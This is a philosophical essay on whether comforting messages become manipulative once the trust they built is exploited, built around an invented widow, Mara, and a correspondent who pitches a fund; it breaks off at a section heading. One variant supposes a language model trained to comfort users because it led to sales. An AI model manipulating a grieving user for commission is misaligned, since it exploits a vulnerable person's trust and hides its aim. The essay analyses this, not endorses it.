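# Does a harmless conversational move become manipulative when it is later exploited?

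## What exactly is being asked?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what other people think, feel or do. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which works by giving someone reasons, and from coercion, which works by force or threat. It has proved hard to define beyond that, and philosophers began trying fairly recently. Shlomo Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025) dates the first philosophical papers on the meaning of the word to the 1970s. Many of the standard examples are brief, such as a guilt trip, a sulk or a misleading hint. Other cases take weeks. Somebody comforts, flatters or befriends another person, and later uses the resulting trust to get something. Looking back, the victim may feel that even the first kind word was manipulation, and the question is whether it was.

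In an invented case, Mara's husband Daniel died in the spring, after thirty-one years of marriage, and she tells a correspondent she knows only through written messages. The correspondent's first message reads: "I'm so sorry about Daniel. You don't have to be good at this." The fifth reads: "Thirty-one years of two cups on the counter. Of course the kitchen feels wrong." The ninth follows a day of paperwork: "You got through the bank and the registry office in one afternoon. That took some doing." The first eleven messages are all like this and contain no requests. The twelfth reads: "You said the savings keep you awake. I know a fund I'd trust with them. Move them over this week and that's one worry less." The correspondent doesn't mention being paid by the fund for every new investor.

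The first eleven messages are *early moves*, which build rapport or stir emotion and contain no request. Message twelve is the *exploiting request*, which uses that trust or feeling to get something from the listener. Few people would defend message twelve, so the dispute is about the other eleven. Examining it requires five versions of the story, with those eleven messages word for word the same in each.

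- In the *planned case*, the correspondent comforts Mara from the start in order to make the request.
- In the *opportunist case*, the comfort has no further purpose. The idea of the request first arises at message twelve.
- In the *abandoned case*, the correspondent comforts Mara in order to make the request but never makes it.
- In the *trained case*, the correspondent is a language model, a program that learned to write from very large amounts of text. It comforts Mara because its training rewarded openings that later led to sales, and there is no sign that it represents a plan.
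- In the *handover case*, one party comforts Mara without ulterior purpose, and another party uses the trust to make the request.

The opportunist case ends the same way as the planned case and differs only in what the comfort was for. The abandoned case has the same purpose as the planned case but ends differently. The trained case has no plan, but the comfort and the sale are still causally linked. In the handover case, one party gives the comfort and another makes the request.

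### Three questions inside one word

Was message five manipulative? The word makes this sound like a single question, but it covers at least three.

One question is what sort of act it was. Another is whether sending the message was wrong, and whether the sender deserves blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls these the "identification question" and the "evaluation question". In one of its examples, an interrogator plays on a captured terrorist's feelings to find out where the bomb is, which looks like manipulation but also looks justified. Some philosophers hold that manipulation always counts against an act, even when other considerations outweigh it. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies this on the ground that manipulation is often useful in ordinary life, where it eases awkwardness and helps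 people cooperate. Someone who agrees with Cohen could call the comfort given to Mara manipulative without meaning it as criticism.

An act can also be wrong without being manipulative. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), the philosopher Robert Noggle imagines a sincere racist who stirs up fears he thinks are warranted. On Noggle's view, this man does not act manipulatively, because he is not trying to lead anyone astray, but he may still be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to share the fears.

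The remaining question is whether anyone could have known at the time that the move was manipulative. Noggle thinks the person acting can always tell, because on his view what matters is that person's own intention. Everyone else has to work out what the speaker believes about the listener, which feelings the speaker thinks are appropriate for her, and what effect the speaker expects the words to have. This is sometimes possible with friends, but Noggle says one can seldom be sure with strangers, and Mara's correspondent is a stranger. A *monitor*, meaning a person or program that watches conversations and can warn, escalate or interrupt, may have only the messages to go on, and the first eleven are identical in all five versions.

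The answers can differ widely in the abandoned case. Mara gets eleven kind messages and keeps her savings, so nobody has got her to do anything with the money. Still, an attempt can be manipulative without succeeding. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a philosophical paper about well-meant meddling, reserves the verb ("Bob manipulated Jane") for attempts that succeed and uses "manipulative behavior" for failed attempts too. On this usage, one can call the comfort manipulative and deny that the correspondent manipulated Mara. Someone who rejects this distinction and thinks manipulation requires a victim can still blame the correspondent for scheming, since the correspondent knew throughout what the messages were for.

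In the opportunist case, by contrast, judging that message twelve turned the earlier comfort into the opening of a manipulative sequence would not imply that the correspondent is to blame for message five. The correspondent had no scheme when writing it, and people console the bereaved every day. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* begins with the observation that we constantly try to cheer each other up and that this cannot be objectionable in general. Any blame would be for message twelve. When message five was written, nobody could have known what it would become part of, not even the correspondent.

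For the trained case, it also matters whether manipulating someone is the same as being manipulative. In *Manipulation*, Todd (2013) describes neuroscientists who steer a man by remote control through a chip in his brain. Todd says they are plainly manipulating him, but it would be odd to call them manipulative, because that word usually implies a vice in how a person treats others. If Todd is right, "Did it manipulate Mara?" and "Was it being manipulative?" can have different answers.

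### What the main accounts look for in a message

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its survey with Irving, who wants Tonya to do some act X, and lists ten tactics he might try. The first is to charm Tonya into wanting to please him by doing X. Without the words "by doing X", this is close to an early move. The literature is awkward to apply here because most accounts describe influence towards a particular choice, and at message five Mara has no choice to make.

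Most of the accounts fall into three families. In the first, manipulation is influence that bypasses or undermines the listener's reason. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a well-known version on which manipulation is hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Applying this family of views to message five means asking how the sentence about the two cups affects Mara. It gives her no argument, but it makes her feel understood, and that feeling makes her trust the correspondent. But if bypassing reason were enough, far too much would count as manipulation. Cohen points out that smiling at a clerk at a service desk bypasses reason, and so does giving a discouraged colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder. Some philosophers therefore require that the influence make the listener's deliberation worse. That is more plausible,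 but at message five it is not obvious which deliberation to examine. Others require a hidden purpose instead of a hidden influence, which shifts attention from Mara's mind to the correspondent's. The encyclopedia's objection is that a teenager nagging for a new phone is manipulative but hides nothing.

Trickery accounts treat deception as one form of manipulation. A manipulator may give someone a false belief, as a liar does, but may also give them an emotion that does not fit the facts or draw their attention to the wrong thing, as Iago does when he works on Othello's jealousy. Little in message five is faulty in these ways, since the kitchen does feel wrong and grief fits a widow's situation. "I'm so sorry about Daniel", in the first message, is harder to judge, because it expresses a feeling that a schemer may not have. Mara's growing trust is harder still, since it is fitting only if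 the correspondent deserves it. Defenders of trickery accounts disagree about whether to judge what is faulty by the speaker's own view or by the truth. This matters in the opportunist case, because at message five the correspondent has no reason to think Mara's trust misplaced, but message twelve suggests that it was.

Cohen also gives an example that a search for falsehoods would miss. You need help from a woman who you know will go to great lengths for anyone who flatters her, so you praise her at every opportunity, always for things you sincerely admire. Cohen counts this as manipulation, even though you have told her nothing untrue.

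On pressure accounts, a manipulator makes refusing harder but stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about informed consent, described a doctor who lets a patient know that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced about the drug but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Message five contains no pressure because Mara has nothing to refuse yet. By message twelve she does, and if she says no she may lose the one person who seems to understand her. The early moves are what made refusing so hard. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others, so its absence from message five does little to show that the message wasn't manipulative.

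One example in the literature, from Cohen, is very like an early move. A person does someone a small kindness only so that the other will feel bound to return it when the person needs much greater help. That sole purpose distinguishes the act from an ordinary small kindness.

### A concept without a sharp edge

Cohen doubts that any of these accounts can be repaired into a definition, and *An Elusive Concept* uses two stories to explain why. In both, David wants to meet a friend of Dina's, who will probably come to a party if Dina does. He tells Dina, truthfully, that people worth knowing professionally will be there. In the first story, Dina has asked him whether she should go, and Cohen sees no manipulation in his reply. In the second, David seeks her out, knowing that she is attracted to him, and Cohen sees manipulation. David's advice is equally good in both stories and his ulterior motive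 is the same, but the stories differ in who started the conversation and what it was likely to mean to Dina. Cohen objects that the definition under test doesn't indicate that these differences matter. We notice that they do because we already have some grasp of what manipulation is.

His own proposal is that "manipulation" names a cluster. Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, lists ten criteria:

- the kind of intention behind the influence
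- how intense that intention is
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for his or her own sake
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan
- how little one would expect such influence in the setting

No single criterion is necessary, but the more criteria an act meets, the closer it comes to a textbook example. People don't apply the list by counting how many are met. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) describes the features of an influence as changing gradually until we begin to see one person operating another like a machine. On this account, the concept of manipulation consists in that perception. Todd had earlier found a similar idea plausible, that cases of manipulation share a family resemblance but no common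 core.

The ten criteria split roughly in half when applied to Mara's messages. The vulnerability of a new widow, the appeal to feeling and the effect on her up to message eleven are the same in every version. The two criteria about intention, the lack of transparency, the self-interest and the grand plan differ between versions. Cohen's view therefore allows an answer that the plain question seems to rule out, that message five was more manipulative in one version than in another, with no line at which manipulation begins. This fits how people talk about such cases, but it is less useful to a monitor, who has to decide whether to interrupt.

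One can also make progress without settling the definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the charge and asking whether influence of that sort is objectionable. For an early conversational move, the most obvious candidates are features of the speaker, the listener or the sequence, and each suggests a possible answer.

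The *intention-based answer* is that an early move is manipulative if the speaker had a certain aim or attitude when making it. Philosophers such as Noggle, Marcia Baron and Michael Klenk disagree about which aim or attitude that is. The *effect-based answer* is that an early move is manipulative because of what it does to the listener, at once or later. The *plan-based answer* is that the sequence itself is manipulative, and a move counts as manipulative because it is a step in that sequence.

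Each of these answers can be combined with any of the three families of accounts. Someone who thinks of manipulation as trickery, for instance, could look for an attempt to mislead Mara, a mistake she makes, or a series of messages that leads her to make one.

| Case | Messages one to eleven | Message twelve | Intention-based verdict on the early moves | Effect-based verdict | Plan-based verdict |
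|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | Comfort in order to make the request | The correspondent makes the request | open | open | open |
| Opportunist | Comfort with no further purpose | The idea arises and the correspondent makes the request | open | open | open |
| Abandoned | Comfort in order to make the request | The request never comes | open | open | open |
| Trained | Comfort that training rewarded because it led to sales | The model makes the request | open | open | open |
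| Handover | Comfort with no ulterior purpose | Another party makes the request | open | open | open |

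## Can a later event change what an earlier act was?

It is odd to say that the comfort Mara received "became" manipulative at message twelve, because this implies that a later event changed an earlier one. In message three, for example, the correspondent sent a few lines of sympathy like the rest, and Mara felt a little better after reading them. That exchange was over by the time the request arrived. If the message has since become manipulative, it changed without anyone doing anything further to it.

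Historians constantly describe past events in terms of what happened later. In 1962 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. In 1618 the Chronicler couldn't have written "The Thirty Years War began in 1618", because nobody could yet know how long the war would last. Danto called such statements *narrative sentences* and defined them as sentences that "refer to at least two time-separated events, and describe the earlier event" (quoted in Roth 2012, *The Pasts*).

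"Message three was an early step in a swindle" is also a narrative sentence. In the opportunist case, the Chronicler couldn't have written it on the day, even knowing everything in the correspondent's mind, because no swindle was under way. In the planned case, the Chronicler could have recorded the scheme, but it might still have been dropped before any request was made, since the abandoned case begins in exactly the same way.

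*What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on his legacy, separates two reasons why full knowledge of the present may not be enough. Sometimes the answer depends on later events. When an animal population splits, no observer can tell whether a new species is beginning, because that depends on what happens over many generations. At other times the facts are all there but people lack the concept, as when Charles Darwin and Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and missed the plain marks of a glacier. Both differ from ordinary ignorance, which more information would fix.

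Mara's ignorance in the planned case is ordinary, because reading the correspondent's private notes would have revealed the plan. In the opportunist case, there was no plan to find. According to the paper, such cases have little practical importance, since everybody knows that an explanation must wait until the facts are settled. That seems right at least for historians, because they can wait.

### New descriptions or new properties?

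One can accept all this and still hold that the past never changes. What happened in 1618 would then be fixed, and people in later centuries would just have more ways to describe it. Danto did not go so far as to say that past events change.

The philosopher David Weberman argued in a 1997 paper that a later event can change what an earlier one was. His main example, as First Things' *Nonfixity of past* summarises it, is the assassination of Yitzhak Rabin in 1995. When Yigal Amir shot Rabin, the event was a shooting, and it became a killing when Rabin died a few hours later. Weberman thinks the event itself changed, not just its description, because it would have remained a shooting if Rabin had lived. He grants that the "skeletal" past is fixed, such as the fact that a certain person raised an arm at a certain time and place. But he thinks the "thick" past, which includes killings and ratified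 treaties, can change, although he concedes that he can't draw a precise line between the two.

The standard objection is that nothing has really happened to the earlier event. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, wherever she was. Philosophers call this a merely relational change, or a "Cambridge change", and Peter Geach held that such changes aren't genuine. First Things' *Cambridge Non-Events* reports a version of the objection from Paul Helm: someone can make their long-dead father a grandfather by having a child, but nothing can happen to a man who no longer exists. Another worry is that there would be no limit to these changes. Everything is related to everything else, so if relational changes are real, message three changes whenever a stranger sneezes, because it becomes a message written before that sneeze.

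On the other hand, Mara became a widow in this way the moment Daniel died, whether or not she was in the room, and few people would say that nothing had happened to her.

Weberman replies that some relational changes are genuine because some things are what they are through their relations. He gives the example of a dollar bill lying in a drawer when the Treasury withdraws it from circulation. The bill is physically the same, yet it has changed more than if someone had torn off a corner. In *Cambridge changes revisited* (1999), he extends the point to social phenomena, artworks and historical events. He sets two conditions to exclude trivial relational changes, which First Things' *Changing past and realism* describes. A chain of causes must connect the earlier event to the later one, and the later event must bear on what kind of event the earlier one was. If someone reads about Rabin's death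 in a newspaper, that meets only the causal condition. Weberman admits that human customs and interests help to decide which later events bear on earlier ones, but he says that once those are in place, it is no longer up to us whether an event has the property.

If Mara would have ignored message twelve without the trust that message three helped to build, the opportunist case meets the causal condition. But the other condition doesn't help, because it depends on the very point people disagree about, which is whether message twelve bears on what kind of act message three was.

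Veli Virmajoki's *Defeating the Ideal Chronicler* (2025) makes a different objection, arguing that Danto's thought experiment confuses the properties of events with the relations between them. *Philosophy of History Confusing Properties, Relations, Truth, and Knowledge* (2026) defends this with the case of a man who becomes a father. A relation between him and the child comes into existence, but none of his own properties change. *Fixity of the Past. The Past Changes but Events Dont* adds a comparison with space. We don't say that the Earth acquires its distance from the Moon at the Moon's location, so we shouldn't say that an event acquires its relation to a later event when the later event happens.

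This dispute matters less for Mara's case than one might expect. Weberman calls the properties in question relational, and Virmajoki accepts that narrative sentences are true. After message twelve, both can therefore say that message three was an early step in a swindle, without saying that its wording, its motive or Mara's feelings on reading it have changed. Currie and Swaim (2021) combine the two outlooks in *Past Facts and the Nature of History*. They hold that past facts don't generally depend on what historians say about them, but that past events still gain new properties as history goes on.

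Weberman (2021), in a review of *The Exemplifying Past*, draws a more useful distinction, between "property change" and "descriptor change". When a rose that Jones planted later wins a prize, Jones's act undergoes a property change, because it becomes the planting of a prize-winning rose. When a historian describes someone who lived long before the word existed as a feminist, only the description changes, because that person was a feminist all along. If "manipulative" is like "prize-winning", message three could become manipulative because of message twelve. If it is like "feminist", message twelve can at most help us see what was already true of message three.

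### When does a killing happen?

The same problem arises in the philosophy of action. Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a single act can have many true descriptions and be intentional under only some of them. In one of Davidson's examples, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action, which is intentional when described as turning on the light but unintentional when described as alerting the burglar. Similarly, Oedipus struck a man intentionally but struck his father unintentionally.

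In both cases, message three comforted Mara and softened her up for a request. The opportunist intended only to comfort her, while the correspondent in the planned case intended both. This difference exists when the correspondent sends the message, so it doesn't depend on any later event.

Other descriptions of an act do depend on later events, and Judith Jarvis Thomson raised a puzzle about them in 1971. *Shooting, Killing, and Dying* (Bennett 1973) discusses a version in which A shoots B in a duel at dawn and B dies of the wound at dusk. The puzzle is when A killed B. Answering "at dawn" suggests that B died that morning, though he lived until dusk. Answering "at dusk" suggests that A did something at dusk, but B may have shot A dead at dawn.

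In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) describes someone who poisons a spaceship's water tank while the ship is still on Earth. The traveller drinks the water on reaching Mars and dies. Davidson identifies the killing with the pouring of the poison. He accepts that the poisoner has therefore killed the traveller long before the traveller dies, though we aren't apt to describe the act that way until the death occurs. He later abandoned this solution for another. Bennett holds that the agent performed one action, at dawn, which "became a killing at dusk", when the victim died. At noon the agent had nothing left to do, but the action was not yet a killing.

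Bennett distinguishes an action's immediate characteristics, which it has when it occurs, from its delayed characteristics, which it acquires later. He "splits" descriptions to show the delayed ones. "Submitting the winning entry" becomes "submitting the entry which later became the winning one", and "a killing" becomes "an action which later became a killing". He argues that the second phrase is perfectly accurate, though awkward English. His opponents reply that the shot was the cause of B's death from the start, and that people only found this out at dusk. Both sides agree that a killing requires a death.

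Bennett also cites legal practice, in which prosecutors charge A with assault and change the charge to homicide when B dies. The law relates a wrong back to its beginning in several other ways, some of which work differently.

Both philosophers notice that the more inevitable B's death is, the more willing we are to say at dawn that A is killing him. Similarly, if the planned correspondent has already drafted message twelve, an onlooker at message eleven might well say "Mara is being swindled". The remark would be baseless in the opportunist case.

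According to Davidson, calling an act a killing describes it by its effect. Calling it a murder also describes it by its cause, since the killer's desire for the death must have helped to bring it about. So before asking whether a description such as "manipulative" can become true later, one has to ask which parts of it concern what came before the act and which concern what came after.

### "Are you busy tonight?"

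A small-scale version of the problem occurs in ordinary talk. Conversation analysts, who study recordings of talk turn by turn, have long been interested in questions such as "Are you busy tonight?" People usually hear this as leading up to something, perhaps an invitation or a request for help. Emanuel Schegloff and Stephen Levinson call such openings *pre-sequences*, and one that leads up to a request is a *pre-request*. The reply usually shows how the listener took the question. "No, why?" invites the request, while "I'm working late" heads it off, so that nobody has to ask or refuse.

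Later turns in a conversation can confirm a listener's understanding of an earlier turn or show it to be wrong. In an exchange that Schegloff analysed, a mother asks her son whether he knows who is going to a meeting. He thinks she is about to tell him and says "Who?" She replies that she doesn't know. He sees his mistake and suggests some names. Her reply corrects his understanding of her first turn without changing what that turn was, since she was asking a plain question from the beginning.

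The reverse can happen too. Someone asks "Are you busy tonight?" out of idle interest, learns that the friend is free and only then thinks of asking for help moving a sofa. The question has now served as a preliminary to a request, although the speaker didn't mean it as one when asking. This is the opportunist case happening within seconds, and it suggests that there is nothing mysterious about a question's later role differing from the speaker's intention.

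Pre-requests also differ from message three because they let the listener know that something is coming and give them a chance to block it. The condolences give Mara no such warning. In the planned case, the correspondent relies on this, since comfort that she recognised as the run-up to a sales pitch would win little trust. The feature that looks manipulative is again present when the message is sent.

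### A step in a manipulation, or a manipulative step?

We can apply Bennett's splitting test to both descriptions of message three. One of them, "an early step in a swindle", splits easily into "a message which later became an early step in a swindle". This seems right for the opportunist case. If the correspondent had died after message eleven, that description would have been false, and message three would have remained a kind note.

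The phrase "a message which later became manipulative" is less convincing. Suppose that in the planned case Mara's sister finds the correspondent's notes after message eight. She would tell Mara that the messages are manipulative, not that they will be if the correspondent goes through with it. At the same stage of the duel, with B wounded but alive, nobody could truly say that A had killed him. "Fatal" and "murderous" differ in the same way. A shot is fatal only if somebody dies of it, but an attack can be murderous even if everyone survives. "Manipulative" seems to work like "murderous" in this respect.

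So a later request isn't necessary for a message to be manipulative, but it might still be sufficient. Suppose that in the handover case a friend comforts Mara, and this teaches her to trust people who write to her, including the stranger who makes the request. If helping to cause the exploitation were enough to make a message manipulative, the friend's condolences would be manipulative because of what the stranger did, which is hard to believe. A later killing can turn a kitchen knife into a murder weapon, but it doesn't make a murderer of the neighbour who lent it for cooking. The friend may still feel terrible. In *Knowledge and Narrative*, van den Akker recalls how Telemachus, in the *Odyssey*, takes the blame for leaving the armoury door open, which let his father's enemies arm themselves. His mistake did lead to harm, but that doesn't mean he attacked anyone.

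The opportunist case is harder because the same person gives the comfort and exploits it. Mara will probably feel that message three was false all along, and she may have a point. Perhaps the correspondent was already someone who would sell a widow a bad fund if the chance came up. In that case Mara's trust was misplaced from the start, and message twelve is evidence of this, but it doesn't change message three, as with the historian's feminist. If the correspondent was decent then and became greedy later, message twelve doesn't even show that her trust was misplaced at the time.

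Later events do seem to overturn some verdicts. Schipper (2022), in *Necessitation and the Changing Past*, discusses the Jamaican team that won the men's 4x100-metre relay at the 2008 Beijing Olympics. In January 2017 the authorities disqualified the team because a retest of one runner had found a banned substance. Schipper thinks it wrong to say that the team never won, and equally wrong to say that it is still the winner. He concludes that the past event changed. I doubt that "manipulative" is a verdict of this kind, because winning a race depends on rules that let officials annul the win. Nobody has that power over message three. Mara may decide that every word was manipulation, but she can be mistaken about this.

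The comparison also fails because officials disqualify a team under a rule that was already in force when it ran, and no such rule governs condolences.

The plan-based answer could still define "manipulative" so that message three becomes manipulative at message twelve. A correspondent who adopted a plan midway could then make old messages manipulative by building on them. The metaphysics of past events doesn't rule this out. But if Mara were told that message three was manipulative in this sense, she would no longer learn how the correspondent meant it or how it affected her when she read it. The definition would also need an extra condition to exclude the friend in the handover case.

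## Is the move manipulative if the speaker already means to exploit it?

The intention-based answer explains why Mara's sister, on finding the correspondent's notes, could call the messages manipulative before the request came, because the correspondent was already planning the sale when writing them. But at message three the planned correspondent wants to make Mara feel better and to gain her trust, and both aims serve the sale. Philosophers who agree that intention matters disagree about which intention makes a message manipulative, and some of their definitions have surprising trouble classifying message three.

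### What is wrong with Mara's state of mind?

The best-known definition comes from Noggle's 1996 paper, which pictures beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. To act manipulatively is to try to move someone's levers away from those settings. This includes trying to produce false beliefs, ill-fitting emotions, misplaced attention, or desires that don't match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. The relevant settings are those the speaker considers ideal for the listener. Manipulation is like lying in this respect, because people lie when they assert what they believe to be false, even if it happens to be true.

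On this view, the same method can be manipulative or harmless. Someone who describes starving children vividly, so that a listener feels as sad as their plight warrants, is using moral persuasion. It would be manipulation if the speaker thought the sadness was out of place. The correspondent apparently doesn't think message three moves Mara away from where she ought to be. Her grief is fitting, and after reading the message she feels a little less alone. A correspondent who wanted nothing from her would have hoped for the same effect. If manipulation depends only on whether the speaker thinks the effect is fitting, message three isn't manipulative even in the planned case.

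Few people will accept that, so defenders of the definition need to find a fault. An obvious candidate is Mara's belief about why the correspondent is writing. She takes the message for sympathy, but its purpose is to prepare her for a sale. Gorin describes a close parallel in *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*. Carlos, who has just had a worrying performance review, tells his boss Lucinda that her reorganisation of the company's distribution system was brilliant. He believes it, but he would have said it even if he had thought her incompetent, because he only wants her favour. Lucinda has heard the same praise from many others and already agrees with it. She is mistaken only about what Carlos is doing, and his plan depends on that mistake. Gorin counts the compliment as both manipulative and deceptive.

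In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk thinks this kind of reply is close to circular. In one of his examples, a politician who doesn't care about the environment wins office by giving good arguments for protecting it. The voters reason well, but a defender of Noggle could say that they still broke a norm against acting on insincere influences. Manipulation would then be trying to make people break a norm against being manipulated.

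This objection is weaker in Mara's case. Voters can assess an argument without knowing why the politician gives it, but much of the comfort of condolences comes from thinking that somebody is sorry. If nobody is, Mara has a false belief, and the norm that beliefs should be true is enough to explain what is wrong with it.

A more awkward objection is that people often conceal their motives. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that speakers have no general duty to reveal their intentions, since such a duty would destroy their privacy. His example is Nicole, whose neighbour Isaac has felt worthless since a stroke. She needs a shelf and was about to buy one, but she asks Isaac, a proud carpenter, to make it. He thinks she came because she needed his help, but her motive was to make him feel better. Cohen calls this manipulation but denies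 that it is deception, because neighbours don't expect each other to announce such motives.

So some very kind acts also involve a false belief about motive, and that belief can't be all that is wrong with message three. Gorin proposes a "Transparency Norm" against hiding one's intentions when they are relevant to the other person's intentions or interests. The correspondent clearly breaks it, since the hidden aim concerns Mara's savings. Nicole may break it too, if Isaac would rather not receive charity, but he has much less to lose than Mara.

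The other candidate is a mistake that Mara hasn't made yet. Noggle describes a couple, Hansel and Gretel, who have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat. On Gretel's turn, Hansel sulks so that she will, out of sympathy, give his preference more weight than it deserves. He can do this without changing any of her beliefs. The planned correspondent is attempting something similar with a delay, and wants Mara's gratitude to influence a decision about her savings by message twelve, when she ought to be thinking about the fund's risks and charges. On this reading, message three is part of an attempt to lead Mara into a mistake, although she isn't making one when she reads it.

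This seems the better explanation because it connects the comfort with what the correspondent wants. It also makes the intention-based answer similar to the plan-based one, since it explains the manipulation by the message's place in a longer scheme.

Even so, the explanation may not cover a correspondent who believes in the fund, as people who live on commission often persuade themselves to do. If the correspondent sincerely thinks that the investment is good for Mara and that she is right to rely on a friend's word, the plan doesn't lead her away from anything the correspondent considers ideal. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, gives the extreme case of Egon, who is convinced that other people's ideal state is whatever serves Egon. He lies, threatens and plays on emotions, yet by Noggle's definition he can never manipulate anyone for his own benefit. Noggle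 accepts a milder result, that children who sulk because they truly think they deserve more attention are not acting manipulatively. Werner objects that the definition leaves it unclear how hard a speaker must try to see things from the listener's side before an opinion counts as being about what is ideal for *her*.

Noggle's 2025 book defends a broader theory, the Mistake Account, which holds that manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mistake may be a faulty mental state or an akratic choice, one made against one's own better judgement. The second kind is meant to cover pressure. It would fit message twelve if Mara thought she ought to ask her sister first and gave in anyway, but it doesn't apply to the early moves, when she has nothing to decide.

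The encyclopedia also mentions a worry that "mistake" doesn't quite capture the sense of violation people often feel when they are manipulated. The abandoned case supports this. Mara makes no bad decision there, but if she ever reads the notes, she will be hurt that someone worked on her for weeks.

### Hidden aims and open ones

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. Their definition seems better able to explain what is wrong with message three, but whether it does depends on what counts as the influence. Mara knows that the message comforts her, and she could easily notice that she is growing fond of the sender. If the influence is just this comfort and growing fondness, it isn't hidden, and it is the same in the opportunist case. If the influence includes its purpose, the planned correspondent hides that purpose, and Mara couldn't easily discover it, because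 the correspondent would lie if she asked. The definition separates the two cases only on this second reading.

Other philosophers include a hidden purpose in the definition of manipulation. Radim Belohrad, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that the manipulator "always projects intentions that differ from her real intentions". The speakers in the planned and abandoned cases fit this description from the first message. The opportunist does not fit it at that point, because the opportunist projects a wish to comfort Mara and has no other intention.

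Gregory Whitfield's definition is more demanding. The manipulator must be trying to get someone to want or do something other than what the manipulator thinks that person already wants, and must use methods that make this intention obscure and deniable. Condolences suit this well, because if the sister complained at message eight, the correspondent could point to eight kind messages and ask what was wrong with them. But the definition would, oddly, exclude the same comfort, with the same concealed commission, if the correspondent believed that Mara already longed to hand her savings to this sort of fund.

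A larger problem is that many manipulators, like the teenager nagging for a phone, hide nothing. Cohen describes a mother who, when her daughter makes a trivial decision, brings up everything she went through to raise her. The daughter sees through this and gives in anyway. Drug companies send attractive representatives to doctors, who know what the visitors want, enjoy the attention and prescribe the drugs. In Gorin's example, someone competing for a promotion keeps drinking in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping the rival will relapse.

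Belohrad replies, first, that a manipulator can't be fully explicit, even though victims may see through the manipulation, and second, that influence with truly open aims is coercion. Cohen answers the first reply by pointing out that placebo pills still work when doctors openly prescribe them as placebos. The second reply defies common sense because it implies that a charming sales representative who is open about their aims coerces a doctor.

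Cohen seems right that manipulation doesn't require a hidden aim. A hidden aim isn't enough either, since a customer who doesn't say why she is buying something doesn't manipulate the seller. Concealment still makes a great difference in Mara's case. The doctors can discount the representative's charm, even if they don't discount it enough, while Mara doesn't know there is anything to discount. If the correspondent had mentioned the commission at the start, the comfort might still have been manipulative, but she could have been wary of it.

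### Carelessness and motives people don't know they have

Klenk thinks it is a mistake to look for a sinister intention. In his view, manipulators fail to care whether their method of influence reveals reasons to the people they influence. A method reveals reasons if it helps people to do, think or feel what they have reason to, because they recognise those reasons.

One of Klenk's examples is a politician who makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents, because their outcry will help his cause. Their anger is apt, so he isn't trying to give them a faulty emotion. Klenk's main test is whether the speaker would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons.

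On this view, comfort can be manipulative even when it is apt. The correspondent who planned the exploitation chose sympathy because it produces trust, and would have switched to jokes or Bible verses if those had worked better. Sympathy is also what a widow needs, but only by coincidence. The view therefore doesn't require any fault in Mara's state of mind.

But ordinary consolers don't think about revealing reasons either. At message three the opportunist wants Mara to feel better and might well have sent anything that cheered her up. Read strictly, Klenk's test could count the comfort as manipulative in the opportunist case too. Klenk does allow that a display of emotion can reveal reasons, so sympathy might pass the test by showing Mara that she has someone to turn to. He also accepts that lovers and friends manipulate each other, often legitimately. But if the early moves are manipulative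 in both cases and wrong in only one, calling them manipulative no longer distinguishes the cases in the way the sister cared about.

Marcia Baron's requirement is closer to what the sister has in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Baron holds that manipulation can consist of aiming to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about how. The manipulator needn't intend to mislead, or even be aware of having that aim. The planned correspondent easily meets this requirement, but the opportunist doesn't, because at message three the opportunist isn't trying to get Mara to do anything.

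Kate Manne goes further, suggesting that people can behave manipulatively even while consciously intending not to. Her example is Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels neglect her. The presents seem like an attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan has no conscious intention of doing so. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone* likewise assumes that intentional behaviour doesn't have to be entirely deliberate or transparent to the person concerned. This is still an intention-based answer because, as Cohen points out, Joan clearly intends to influence her relatives and just doesn't describe it to herself as manipulation.

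If Manne is right, it is harder to be sure that a case is the opportunist one. A correspondent may honestly report that the idea of the fund first came up at message twelve, but have been giving Mara special attention ever since she mentioned her savings. That would be something like a planned case in which the planner doesn't know about the plan. Joan would also be a counterexample to Noggle's claim that people can always tell whether they are acting manipulatively.

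These disagreements matter for people who befriend others in case they prove useful. A consultant, for example, might remember everybody's birthday and ask after their children with no request in mind, and he may never make one. On Belohrad's view, he is manipulative from the start if he presents his interest as purely friendly. On Noggle's 1996 definition, he may not be manipulative if he likes these people and isn't trying to give them a false impression. On Klenk's view, it matters whether he would stop remembering birthdays if something else won people over faster. For Baron, the answer depends on whether wanting goodwill for some unspecified future use counts as wanting people to do something. Manne's examples imply that the consultant's indignant denial wouldn't settle the matter.

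Noggle also thinks that genuine friendship rests on an implicit agreement to renounce manipulation. The consultant hasn't decided to exploit anyone, but his friends assume he has ruled it out, and he hasn't. They have a fair complaint about that, though a milder one than Mara has against someone who already means to ask.

### "I will ask if she turns out to be rich"

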